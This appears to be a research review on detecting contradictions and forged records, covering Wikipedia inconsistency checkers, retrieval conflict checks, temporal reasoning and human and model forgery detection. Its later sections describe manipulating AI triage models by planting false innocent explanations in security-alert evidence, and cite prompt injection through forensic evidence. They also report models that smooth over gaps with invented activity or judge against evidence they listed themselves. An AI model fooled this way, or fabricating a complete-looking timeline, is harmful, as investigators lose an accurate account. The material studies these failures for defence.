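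Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes on one article with it and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so it doesn't show how much time editors would waste using CLAIRE on an article with none.

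The earlier 3.3% estimate for contradictions in English Wikipedia comes from the same study. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of them (3.3%), so about half of the flags were false alarms. The study reports the rate as "at least 3.3%", which accounts for contradictions that CLAIRE missed but not for sampling error. Its 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so "at least 1.6%" would be a safer claim.

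WikiCollide is a test set of 955 facts, 331 of which contradict something else in Wikipedia. CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, distinguished these from the other facts with an AUC of 0.75. A simpler system that ran one search and asked GPT-4o once about all the results reached 0.73, so CLAIRE's repeated searching added little. The labels may favour CLAIRE, because annotators relied on the evidence it had found and would probably have labelled a fact consistent if CLAIRE had missed the contradiction.

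One contradiction in WikiCollide is visible only when three passages are read together. The first dates the earliest decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. The second says this sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and the third dates that seal impression to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. A system that compares the first passage with each of the others separately could easily miss the contradiction.

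Shared names were a common cause of false alarms in every system tested. For example, one article gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859 and another gives 1805. The first article is about a half-brother of the gunmaker John Browning, and the second is about their father.

### Checking documents as they arrive

Keeping a whole store of documents consistent takes many more comparisons than checking one fact. Comparing every pair among *n* passages takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 369,370 for 860 passages.

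Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a system that avoids most of these comparisons by checking each passage when it enters the store:

1. It splits a new PDF into passages of up to 1,000 characters.
2. For each passage, it finds the 30 most similar ones in the store and keeps those that come from other files and score above 0.55 for similarity.
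3. GPT-4o mini compares the new passage with each of these and reports any conflict, its confidence and its reasons.
4. The system holds back a conflicting passage until the user has seen both texts and made a decision.

The researchers tested this on 100 documents and a copy of each with false answers substituted into some passages. The resulting 860 passages required only 617 comparisons. GPT-4o mini found 79% of the conflicting pairs it was given, and 95% of its reports were correct. The user would have had to make 173 decisions, seven of them about false alarms.

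For questions about the altered facts, the check cut the share in which a false passage reached the answering model from 85% to 18%. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 or 5.5 points, depending on how the system ranked passages, and neither gain was statistically significant. These figures depend on a simulated user who always chose the right version.

The system did worse on real contradictions from *WikiContradict*, where GPT-4o mini recognised 75% of the explicit ones and 54% of those that required reasoning. The similarity filter would have discarded 16% of the pairs before they reached the model. Together, the two steps would catch about 60% of the contradictions. This fits the earlier finding that contradictions are harder to find when the two conflicting statements share little wording. But in the PDFs, GPT-4o mini also missed pairs that were identical except for one name or number, because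 it detected the difference but treated it as unimportant.

The system accepts a conflict only if GPT-4o mini's stated confidence is above 0.40. Zahweh and colleagues set this threshold low because a false alarm gives the user one extra decision to make, while a missed conflict enters the store unnoticed. But when they tested the model on pairs of sentences, its confidence in every conflict it reported was between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never changed a verdict, and a threshold of 0.80 wouldn't have either. OpenAI's o3-mini had a similar problem in the tests of CLAIRE, where its inconsistency scores clustered near 0 and 1. A team that wants fewer false alarms needs a better filter than the model's stated confidence.

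GPT-4o mini raised more false alarms on longer passages. When new passages contained six claims instead of one, it still found about 85% of the conflicts, but it wrongly flagged 56 of 300 consistent passages, up from 22. The system also doesn't compare text from the same file, so a company filing that contradicts itself would enter the store without a warning.

### Checking time statements together

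R1, R2 and R3 would also get past this system, even in three separate files, because no two of them conflict. A joint check can catch them. Draw an arrow from the earlier event to the later one in each record:

- R1: badge entry → login
- R2: ticket closing → badge entry
- R3: login → ticket closing

The arrows lead from the badge entry to the login, then to the ticket closing, and back to the badge entry. The badge entry would have to come before itself, so the records can't all be true. Reversing R3 turns its arrow around and removes the loop.

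A program can look for such loops by following each arrow once, so it can check fifty records quickly without testing each of their roughly quadrillion subsets. The records in a loop are the ones that together produce the contradiction.

Arrows alone can't handle durations, such as "the login came at least ten minutes later". Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, include these by writing each statement as a limit on the difference between two times. In their main example, John and Fred travel to work. Suppose John took the bus and Fred used a carpool. Five of the facts in the story then give these limits, in minutes:

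| Statement | Limit |
|---|---|
| John left home at 7:10 or later | 7:00 − John left ≤ −10 |
| The bus takes at least 60 minutes | John left − John arrived ≤ −60 |
| John arrived at most 20 minutes after Fred left | John arrived − Fred left ≤ 20 |
| The carpool takes at least 40 minutes | Fred left − Fred arrived ≤ −40 |
| Fred arrived by 8:10 | Fred arrived − 7:00 ≤ 70 |

Every time appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides add up to zero, while the right-hand sides add up to −20. Since zero is not less than or equal to −20, the five statements contradict each other. John can't have arrived before 8:10, so Fred can't have left before 7:50. Fred therefore can't have arrived before 8:30, which is 20 minutes too late.

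Dechter and colleagues credit earlier researchers with a theorem that a set of such limits is consistent exactly when no loop adds up to a negative number. If there is no such loop, the same calculation produces a timeline that fits every statement. For example, if John drove instead, he could have left at 7:20 and arrived at 7:50, while Fred left at 7:30 and arrived at 8:10.

The calculation is fast as long as each statement gives a single range, but alternatives joined by "or" make it harder. In the full story, John came by car or bus and Fred by car or carpool, so there are four combinations to check. Twenty such two-way choices would give more than a million combinations, although a program can often rule out many of them at once.

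Unlike a model, the program finds every contradiction among the limits it receives, with no false alarms. But it covers only statements about time, so it would not find the error in the school enrolment table, because finding that error requires adding up a column.

### Errors before the check begins

The graph works only if its statements match the records. If a model writes "login" when it extracts R1 and "sign-in" when it extracts R3, the program treats them as two events and finds no loop. If the model merges the morning's badge entry with the one after lunch, the program may report a contradiction between records that are both correct.

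*Time as Structure* (2026) describes a detector that compares dates and periods in pairs of legal documents. It found all five planted conflicts in the documents used to develop it, with no false alarms, but only one of four new conflicts in each of three runs. All the misses came from the extraction step, which left out one event and named another in Dutch in one run and in English in the next. Four conflicts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that a detector that does well on familiar documents can miss new conflicts because of errors made before the comparison step.

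Fixed rules can do some of the matching for database records. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, using a copy of a phone's data from a forensics competition. Their program gives each database row an identifier before GPT-4 reads the row. To make the identifier, the program calculates a hash from the phone's ID, the file's location and the database's name, then adds the table name and row number. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same input.

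Each item GPT-4 extracts from a row keeps that row's identifier, so the program can group items without using a model to decide whether they belong together, and an investigator can trace each one to its source. GPT-4 extracted 42 items, of which 40 were correct. The program merged them into 26 records, 24 of them correct, and 68 of the 72 links between items were right. Khatiwala and colleagues also report that the system found all the relevant evidence, but their calculation assumes that it missed nothing. They didn't test a version without the identifiers, so the study doesn't measure how much the identifiers help.

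These identifiers refer to rows rather than events, so the door log's entry and the guard's note about the same arrival would have different identifiers. A program would need something the two records share, such as an employee number, to connect them.

The study also uses GPT-4 to correct "inconsistencies" in each item before comparing the items. This order is risky because if the model changes 10:00 to 9:00 to match the other records, it removes the contradiction and leaves no sign of it.

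One of the paper's examples shows why the original row matters. The raw data contain the Gmail address "heisenbergercarro", and the cleaned version is "heisenbergcarro". Elsewhere, the paper gives the longer spelling as the extracted address. The shorter one is probably right. In the raw data, the number 25, written in hexadecimal, comes just before the address, and the number 12 comes before a 12-character phone number. If these numbers give the length of what follows, the address should have 25 characters. Including "@gmail.com", the shorter spelling has 25 and the longer one has 27. An investigator who had only the cleaned address could not have checked this.

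### Keeping both versions on record

A system that finds a conflict needs a way to record it. Many memory systems either overwrite the old value or keep every value and leave the model to resolve the conflict at each query. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) presents a system that can mark a fact as contested. For each fact, it stores a current value, any alternatives, and the reports they came from. When a new report arrives, a small model, Qwen3-4B, classifies it as supporting the current value, replacing it, showing that it was wrong, or conflicting with it without settling which is right. If the guard's note gives the arrival time as 9:00 and the door log gives 10:00, the system should keep both times as contested until, say, a technician confirms that the door's clock was an hour fast.

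Qin and Lu tested this with 140 pairs of reports that placed the same object in different locations and gave no reason to prefer either. Eight irrelevant events followed each pair, and then a check established the right location. The system flagged every conflict before the check and gave the right location 97.9% of the time after it. With a plain store of all the reports, the same model flagged 96.4% of the conflicts but gave the right location only 57.1% of the time after the check. The system's main benefit was therefore keeping track of how the conflict had been settled. All 140 pairs conflicted, so the test doesn't show how often the system would mark compatible reports as contested.

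The approach did worse on ordinary conversations in which users had updated earlier facts. Answering from the system's stored values gave 52.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for retrieving relevant messages. Extraction was again the main problem. In one conversation, an amount changed from $350,000 to $400,000 in a passing remark about buying a home, and Qwen3-4B extracted neither figure. A larger model extracted both and raised accuracy to 61.5%, but it still often stored the same fact under different names. When that happens, the system doesn't compare the two values, so it misses the conflict.

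The system also decides which value is newer by the order in which reports arrive. This works for a user who sends corrections as they happen, but it could mislead an investigator who receives the door log a week after the guard's note. If the model treats the log as an update instead of a conflict, 10:00 becomes the current value only because it arrived last. The system still keeps the old value. In a separate test, it restored the earlier value every time a user withdrew a mistaken update, which a version that deleted old values could never do.

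### Showing the model its own conflicts

A system can also tell a model about a conflict and ask it to answer again. *ConflictScore* tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model read ten web pages and chose between two answers. It then checked whether each page supported or contradicted its claims, and answered again using the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the middle column, the prompt encouraged models to weigh the evidence but gave no information about conflicts.

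| Model | Web pages only | With advice to weigh evidence | With conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

Feedback beat the advice by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the feedback, because the models in the middle column answered only once. Still, on questions where it had detected a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and spoiled only 5 of its 171 right ones. The paper's text gives the share of spoiled answers as below 3%, but its table shows nearly 4% for GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-20b.

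In one of the spoiled answers, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. The feedback then showed that the pages disagreed but not which ones to trust, and the model switched to answering that chewing was illegal too, because that claim appeared on more of the pages.

The method takes a lot of computation for long reports, because the model compares every claim with every document. A report with 60 claims and 20 sources needs 1,200 comparisons.

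### Who settles the conflict

In the Singapore example, the model that made the mistake also settled the conflict. Qin and Lu also let a model decide, but theirs can wait for more evidence. CLAIRE leaves the decision to Wikipedia's editors, and Zahweh and colleagues leave it to the person who uploads the document. That person can keep the old passage, keep the new one, write a replacement, or keep both and mark them as a known conflict. The last option is the safest when nobody can tell which passage is right, because it doesn't discard what may be the only correct record.

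The graph doesn't show which version is correct, because removing any one of R1, R2 and R3 breaks the loop. A program that deletes records until the file is consistent could therefore just as easily delete a true one. A reason to drop R2 in particular has to come from outside the loop, such as knowing that an analyst inferred it by comparing the ticket with a badly set clock.

Human review takes time. WikiCollide's paid annotators, who all had graduate degrees, spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, even with the evidence already collected for them. At that pace, checking the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged out of 700 from Wikipedia would take nearly five hours, about half of it spent on false alarms. Reviewers can save some of this time by starting with the conflicts that would change a decision, such as whether the employee was in the building when the break-in happened.

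## Is a forged story with small inconsistencies flagged or smoothed over?

Models probably smooth over many forged stories with small inconsistencies, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the closest experiment, which simulated a company's security alerts, Google's Gemini 4 dismissed 21 of 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. Plausible false explanations led it to dismiss more. People also miss forgeries. Three experienced loan reviewers pointed to real evidence of forgery in only about a tenth of the altered documents they judged.

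### What a small inconsistency says about forgery

Suppose an employee stole a laptop from the office at 9:30 and wants to hide having been there at the time. The employee changes the arrival time in the door log from 9:00 to 10:00, but overlooks a server record of a login at the employee's desk at 9:05. A model writing a timeline could point out that the login came before the recorded arrival. It could also smooth over the inconsistency with an explanation that isn't in the file, such as a colleague borrowing the employee's password.

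A door clock that runs an hour fast would produce an identical file, so how strongly the flaw suggests forgery depends on how common such flaws are in forged and genuine files. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files are forged, and 40% of the forged ones contain a flaw like this. The table shows the results if 2% or 20% of the genuine files contain one too.

| | 2% of genuine files have a flaw | 20% of genuine files have a flaw |
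|---|---|---|
| Forged files with a flaw (of 50) | 20 | 20 |
| Genuine files with a flaw (of 950) | 19 | 190 |
| Chance that a file with a flaw is forged | 51% | 10% |
| Chance that a file without a flaw is forged | 3% | 4% |

If the flaw appears in 40% of forged files and 2% of genuine ones, finding it multiplies the odds of forgery by 20. If it appears in 20% of genuine files, finding it only doubles the odds.

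These rates are invented, and the true ones will vary with the kind of file. Honest conflicts are common in some collections, as the 3.3% estimate for Wikipedia's facts shows, so a long genuine file could easily contain one. A mistyped page number is weak evidence of forgery because it is about as likely in a genuine file as in a forged one. A login recorded before the person arrived is more suspicious, because a forger could cause it by changing one time and forgetting to change another.

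Several flaws aren't always stronger evidence of forgery than one. A single fast clock can put dozens of door entries in the wrong order, and these should count as one error. If forgers proofread more carefully than honest clerks, a flaw could make forgery less likely. For example, if 5% of files were forged, and flaws appeared in 10% of forged files and 20% of genuine ones, the chance that a flawed file was forged would be under 3%.

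### Why a consistent file may still be false

If the employee also changes the login time to 10:05, the contradiction disappears but the story is still false. A file with no contradictions lowers the chance of forgery only slightly, from 5% to 3% or 4% in the last row of the table.

It is hard to make every record fit a false story. In *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025), ten computer science students had two weeks to make two events on a running computer appear in the opposite order. Some left inconsistent timestamps, and trying to clean up could leave new traces. The researchers conclude that perfect forgeries may be nearly impossible.

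Examiners with a whole computer to search are good at catching forgeries. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) had students forge disk images and then sort forged images from genuine ones, and nobody mistook a forgery for an original. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling ran similar experiments on copies of computer memory, and the students and forensic professionals who took part detected most but not all of the forgeries. A forger can get far more wrong in a disk or memory copy than in a file of four or five records.

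A record that the forger couldn't change is a better check than consistency. Three of the ten students decided against altering an email partly because a mail server might hold an untouched copy. Of the 961 files without a flaw in the 2% column, 30 are forged. Suppose a guard's independent note agrees with the file in 95% of genuine cases and 10% of forged ones. The chance of forgery then falls from 3% to 0.3% if the note agrees and rises to 37% if it disagrees. If the forger also wrote the note, it would agree either way, and the chance would stay at 3%.

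Some models treat copies of a report as confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models judged false reports about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three reprints of it. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Both models ignored a note that the copies came from one source, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account. But the researchers gave Gemini this information, so the result doesn't show that it could work out on its own which reports were independent.

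False evidence can also persuade a model because it has no obvious flaws. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into false claims and to write supporting evidence that contained no instructions. Over several rounds, the model also looked for conflicts with well-known facts and rewrote the evidence to remove them. GPT-5 then rated its belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

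| False claims | No evidence | Evidence after one round | Evidence after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehoods | 1.19 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| True context with some false details | 1.70 | 3.28 | 3.65 |
| Subtle distortions | 1.94 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

This is close to a test of how a model responds to different levels of inconsistency, because later versions should contain fewer conflicts. But the evidence conflicted with general knowledge rather than with other items in the file, and rewriting may have made it more persuasive in other ways. Experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so a careful reader with no other sources might also have believed many of the claims. GPT-5's ratings therefore show how much false evidence can influence a model, but not that it missed flaws it should have caught.

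### Attacks that models explained away

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the computer systems of a 200-employee company. Attacks left traces in the logs of several systems, alongside innocent events that resembled attacks, such as staff using unusual access privileges during an emergency. A program combined suspicious signals into alerts. A model then read each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close it as harmless. The prompt included an instruction to treat everything in the logs as untrusted.

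The table covers a day and a half. In that time, the program detected 39 attacks, and the model saw part of an attack in 59 alerts. An attack counts as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| | False alerts left per day | Alerts on attacks closed (of 59) | Attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
| Flash-Lite with limits | 7.3 | 17 | 11 |
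| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |

The limits are fixed rules outside the model. They let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90% and the program rates the alert's risk below 0.9. The limits caught six of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite would otherwise have missed, but added 4.6 false alerts a day.

Canale then simulated an attacker who adds a false but innocent explanation to the evidence and tries again if the model doesn't close the case. Flash-Lite had already closed 19 of 46 cases with no explanation added. Within eight attempts, the attacker got it to close 56% of the rest, for a total of about 34. Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of 28 cases, and the attacker got it to close 17% of the rest, for a total of about 8. The limits cut these additional closures from 56% to 30% for Flash-Lite and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4.

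Text that told the models what to conclude rarely worked. Flash-Lite closed one case because of it, and Gemini 4 closed none. The successful explanations contained only claims, so a defence that looks for hidden instructions would have found nothing.

Stricter rules helped more when Canale also improved the alerts. In the complete system, severe signals and high-risk alerts go straight to human analysts, and the model decides only the rest. Over three simulated periods, the program detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached an analyst regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, and false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, the model missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

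The attacker with false explanations also failed against the complete system in all seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. The guard's note protects against an altered door log in the same way. With only seven attacks, however, the true success rate could be as high as about a third.

The simulation doesn't show how often models miss contradictions. Canale reports whether the model closed each alert, but a model could close an alert because it overlooked a contradiction or because the false explanation was consistent with everything in the alert.

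False reassurance doesn't always work either. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which planted reassurances did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing code. In the paper's own proof of concept, a model reported that a planted claim was contradicted once it had access to the exhibit that contradicted it. However, the claim also carried an instruction, so this wasn't a clean test of false evidence.

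### When an official record is wrong

A forged record will often look official, and models may trust official-looking records over other documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with records that were incomplete rather than forged. Models had to judge whether an answer citing an internet standard was correct, given the titles, dates and summaries of that standard and a newer one that had replaced it.

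In some runs, the models also received a line from a register of standards. The researchers had deleted some entries from the register, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

| Model | Documents alone | Documents and faulty register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
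| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When the models missed an error, they mostly passed it without comment. Shah and colleagues later gave them the option to report that the register conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other three models rarely or never did. So Gemini had apparently noticed many of the conflicts but had lacked a suitable way to report them.

Trusting a publisher's register over an inference from two summaries is often sensible, so these numbers don't prove that the models reasoned badly. When warned that the register might be incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the cases they had started to miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A model given a forged door log might behave similarly, but someone would have to test that.

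### What a model's suspicion is worth

The forgery calculation also applies to a model's warnings. A warning's value as evidence depends on how much more often the model flags forged items than genuine ones. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for scientific papers in *BadScientist*. They had GPT-5 write papers reporting experiments nobody had run, and mixed 50 of them with 50 real conference submissions. The fabricated papers contained no instructions to the reader.

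The table gives flag rates from that test and, for comparison, the share of alerts that Gemini 4 left open in Canale's first test. The last column assumes that 5% of items are forged papers or attacks.

| Model and task | Forged papers or attacks flagged | Genuine papers or false alerts flagged | Chance that a flagged item is forged or an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4, security alerts | 64% | 10% | 25% |
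| GPT-4.1, fabrication check | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| o3, review with fabrication check | 82% | 45% | 9% |
| o3, fabrication check only | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| o4-mini, fabrication check only | 64% | 74% | 4% |

When its only task was to check for fabrication, OpenAI's o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. If 5% of papers were fabricated, a paper it flagged would have only a 6% chance of being fabricated. o4-mini flagged real papers slightly more often than fabricated ones, though with 50 of each the difference could be due to chance. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. The fabricated papers also may not have contradicted themselves. If their invented numbers were consistent, the text alone contained little evidence of fabrication.

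Suspicion also had a limited effect on the verdicts. In ordinary reviews, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26–51% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had written them, but still scored 26–52% of those papers high enough for acceptance. Other models have gone against evidence they listed themselves. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. Two open-weight models gave one-sided verdicts on 58 and 37 claims where the evidence conflicted. For 27 and 13 of those claims, respectively, the model's own list included evidence for the other side.

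### How people do with altered documents

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three freelancers with experience reviewing loan documents what looked like three loan applications. To make them, the researchers took 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms from one person, with consent, and used AI agents to replace that person's identity with those of invented applicants. The editing left mismatched account and taxpayer numbers, which the researchers knew about and kept. They asked the reviewers to do an ordinary check and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but didn't tell them the files had been edited.

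The reviewers returned 132 judgements and called 115 of the files clear. The researchers compared every stated concern with the original documents. In 14 cases (10.6%), the reviewer had pointed to something the editing had caused.

| Mismatched numbers in the file | Files judged | Concerns caused by the editing |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only with other files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
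| None found | 31 | 0 |

All 14 concerns involved mismatched numbers. Some reviewers also thought statements looked cropped or edited, but the originals looked the same. Three other files raised suspicion only because of genuine features, such as a large transfer.

Like the models that checked personnel policies, the reviewers did worse when two conflicting details were in different documents. The comparison is confounded because the kinds of document differed too. For example, most of the files with no mismatch were credit card statements, while tax forms and payroll records made up much of the middle group.

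A lender decides on a whole application, and one mismatched taxpayer number might be enough to stop it, so the 10.6% also doesn't mean that nine out of ten forged applications would succeed. The reviewers may also have had little time. They received $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows one to four minutes per file.

The study included no genuine applications, so it can't show how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. Genuine applications can look inconsistent too, because people have several accounts, move house and receive statements that hide different digits of the same number. The researchers work for a company that sells software for detecting document fraud, so they have an interest in showing that people miss it, though they describe the limits of their sample plainly.

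No published study seems to have given the same forged files to people and current models. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (Sudhakaran and Kshetri, 2026) gives an example of smoothing over from a related task, in which ChatGPT had to reconstruct a user's activities from incomplete copies of a phone's memory. It filled the gaps with activities for which there was no evidence and produced a timeline that looked complete, whereas human investigators marked the gaps. The comparison covered only about 20 cases or prompts across several tasks, and the researchers judged the results by hand, so it doesn't establish how often ChatGPT would fill such gaps or investigators would mark them.

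### The test that is missing

No published test seems to give models forged files that contain flaws of different sizes but no instructions, alongside genuine files with the same flaws. Breitinger and colleagues likewise write that no existing benchmark measures whether an attack contained in evidence ends up affecting a forensic conclusion.

A researcher could build such a test from invented incidents, each written in four versions. The versions here use the stolen laptop example, and in all of them the employee really arrived at 9:00.

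| Version | Door log | Login record | What a good report would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and consistent | 9:00 | 9:05 | The employee arrived at 9:00. |
| Genuine, with a fast door clock | 10:00 | 9:05 | The records conflict, so someone should check the door log. |
| Forged, with a flaw | 10:00 | 9:05 | The records conflict, so someone should check the door log. |
| Forged and consistent | 10:00 | 10:05 | The records put the arrival at 10:00, but no independent source confirms it. |

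The two versions with a flaw are identical, so no model could tell them apart by reading them. A model that calls one of them a forgery must be wrong about the other. The difference should appear only when the model requests another record, such as a backup of the door log that the employee couldn't alter. The backup would show 10:00 if the clock was fast and 9:00 if somebody changed the log. An agent could then earn credit for requesting the backup and interpreting it correctly.

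The researcher could grade the flaws by making some explicit, like this one, and others implicit, like the conflict between R1, R2 and R3. The flaws could also vary in size, from a login 55 minutes before the arrival to one a minute before it. Each flawed file would need a consistent version that differs in only one time. The false time could appear sometimes in an official log and sometimes in an employee's email, to test whether models defer to whichever looks more official.

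The researcher should give the model an ordinary task, such as writing an incident report. A warning should count only if it is specific enough to lead the reader to the conflict, the standard Breitinger and colleagues used for their own demonstrations. The researcher should also record the model's conclusion, its stated confidence, and any explanation it adds that is not in the file. In a separate session, the researcher would ask the model directly whether the records conflict, to help distinguish conflicts it missed from those it noticed but didn't report.

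AgentAbstain's results for conflicting evidence rest on 30 pairs, whereas a test with 400 incidents would have a margin of error of about five percentage points on each flag rate. That test would still only show how models treat the flaws. To work out how likely a flagged file is to be forged, an investigator would also need to know how often the same flaws appear in genuine files of that kind, which only a sample of real files could show.
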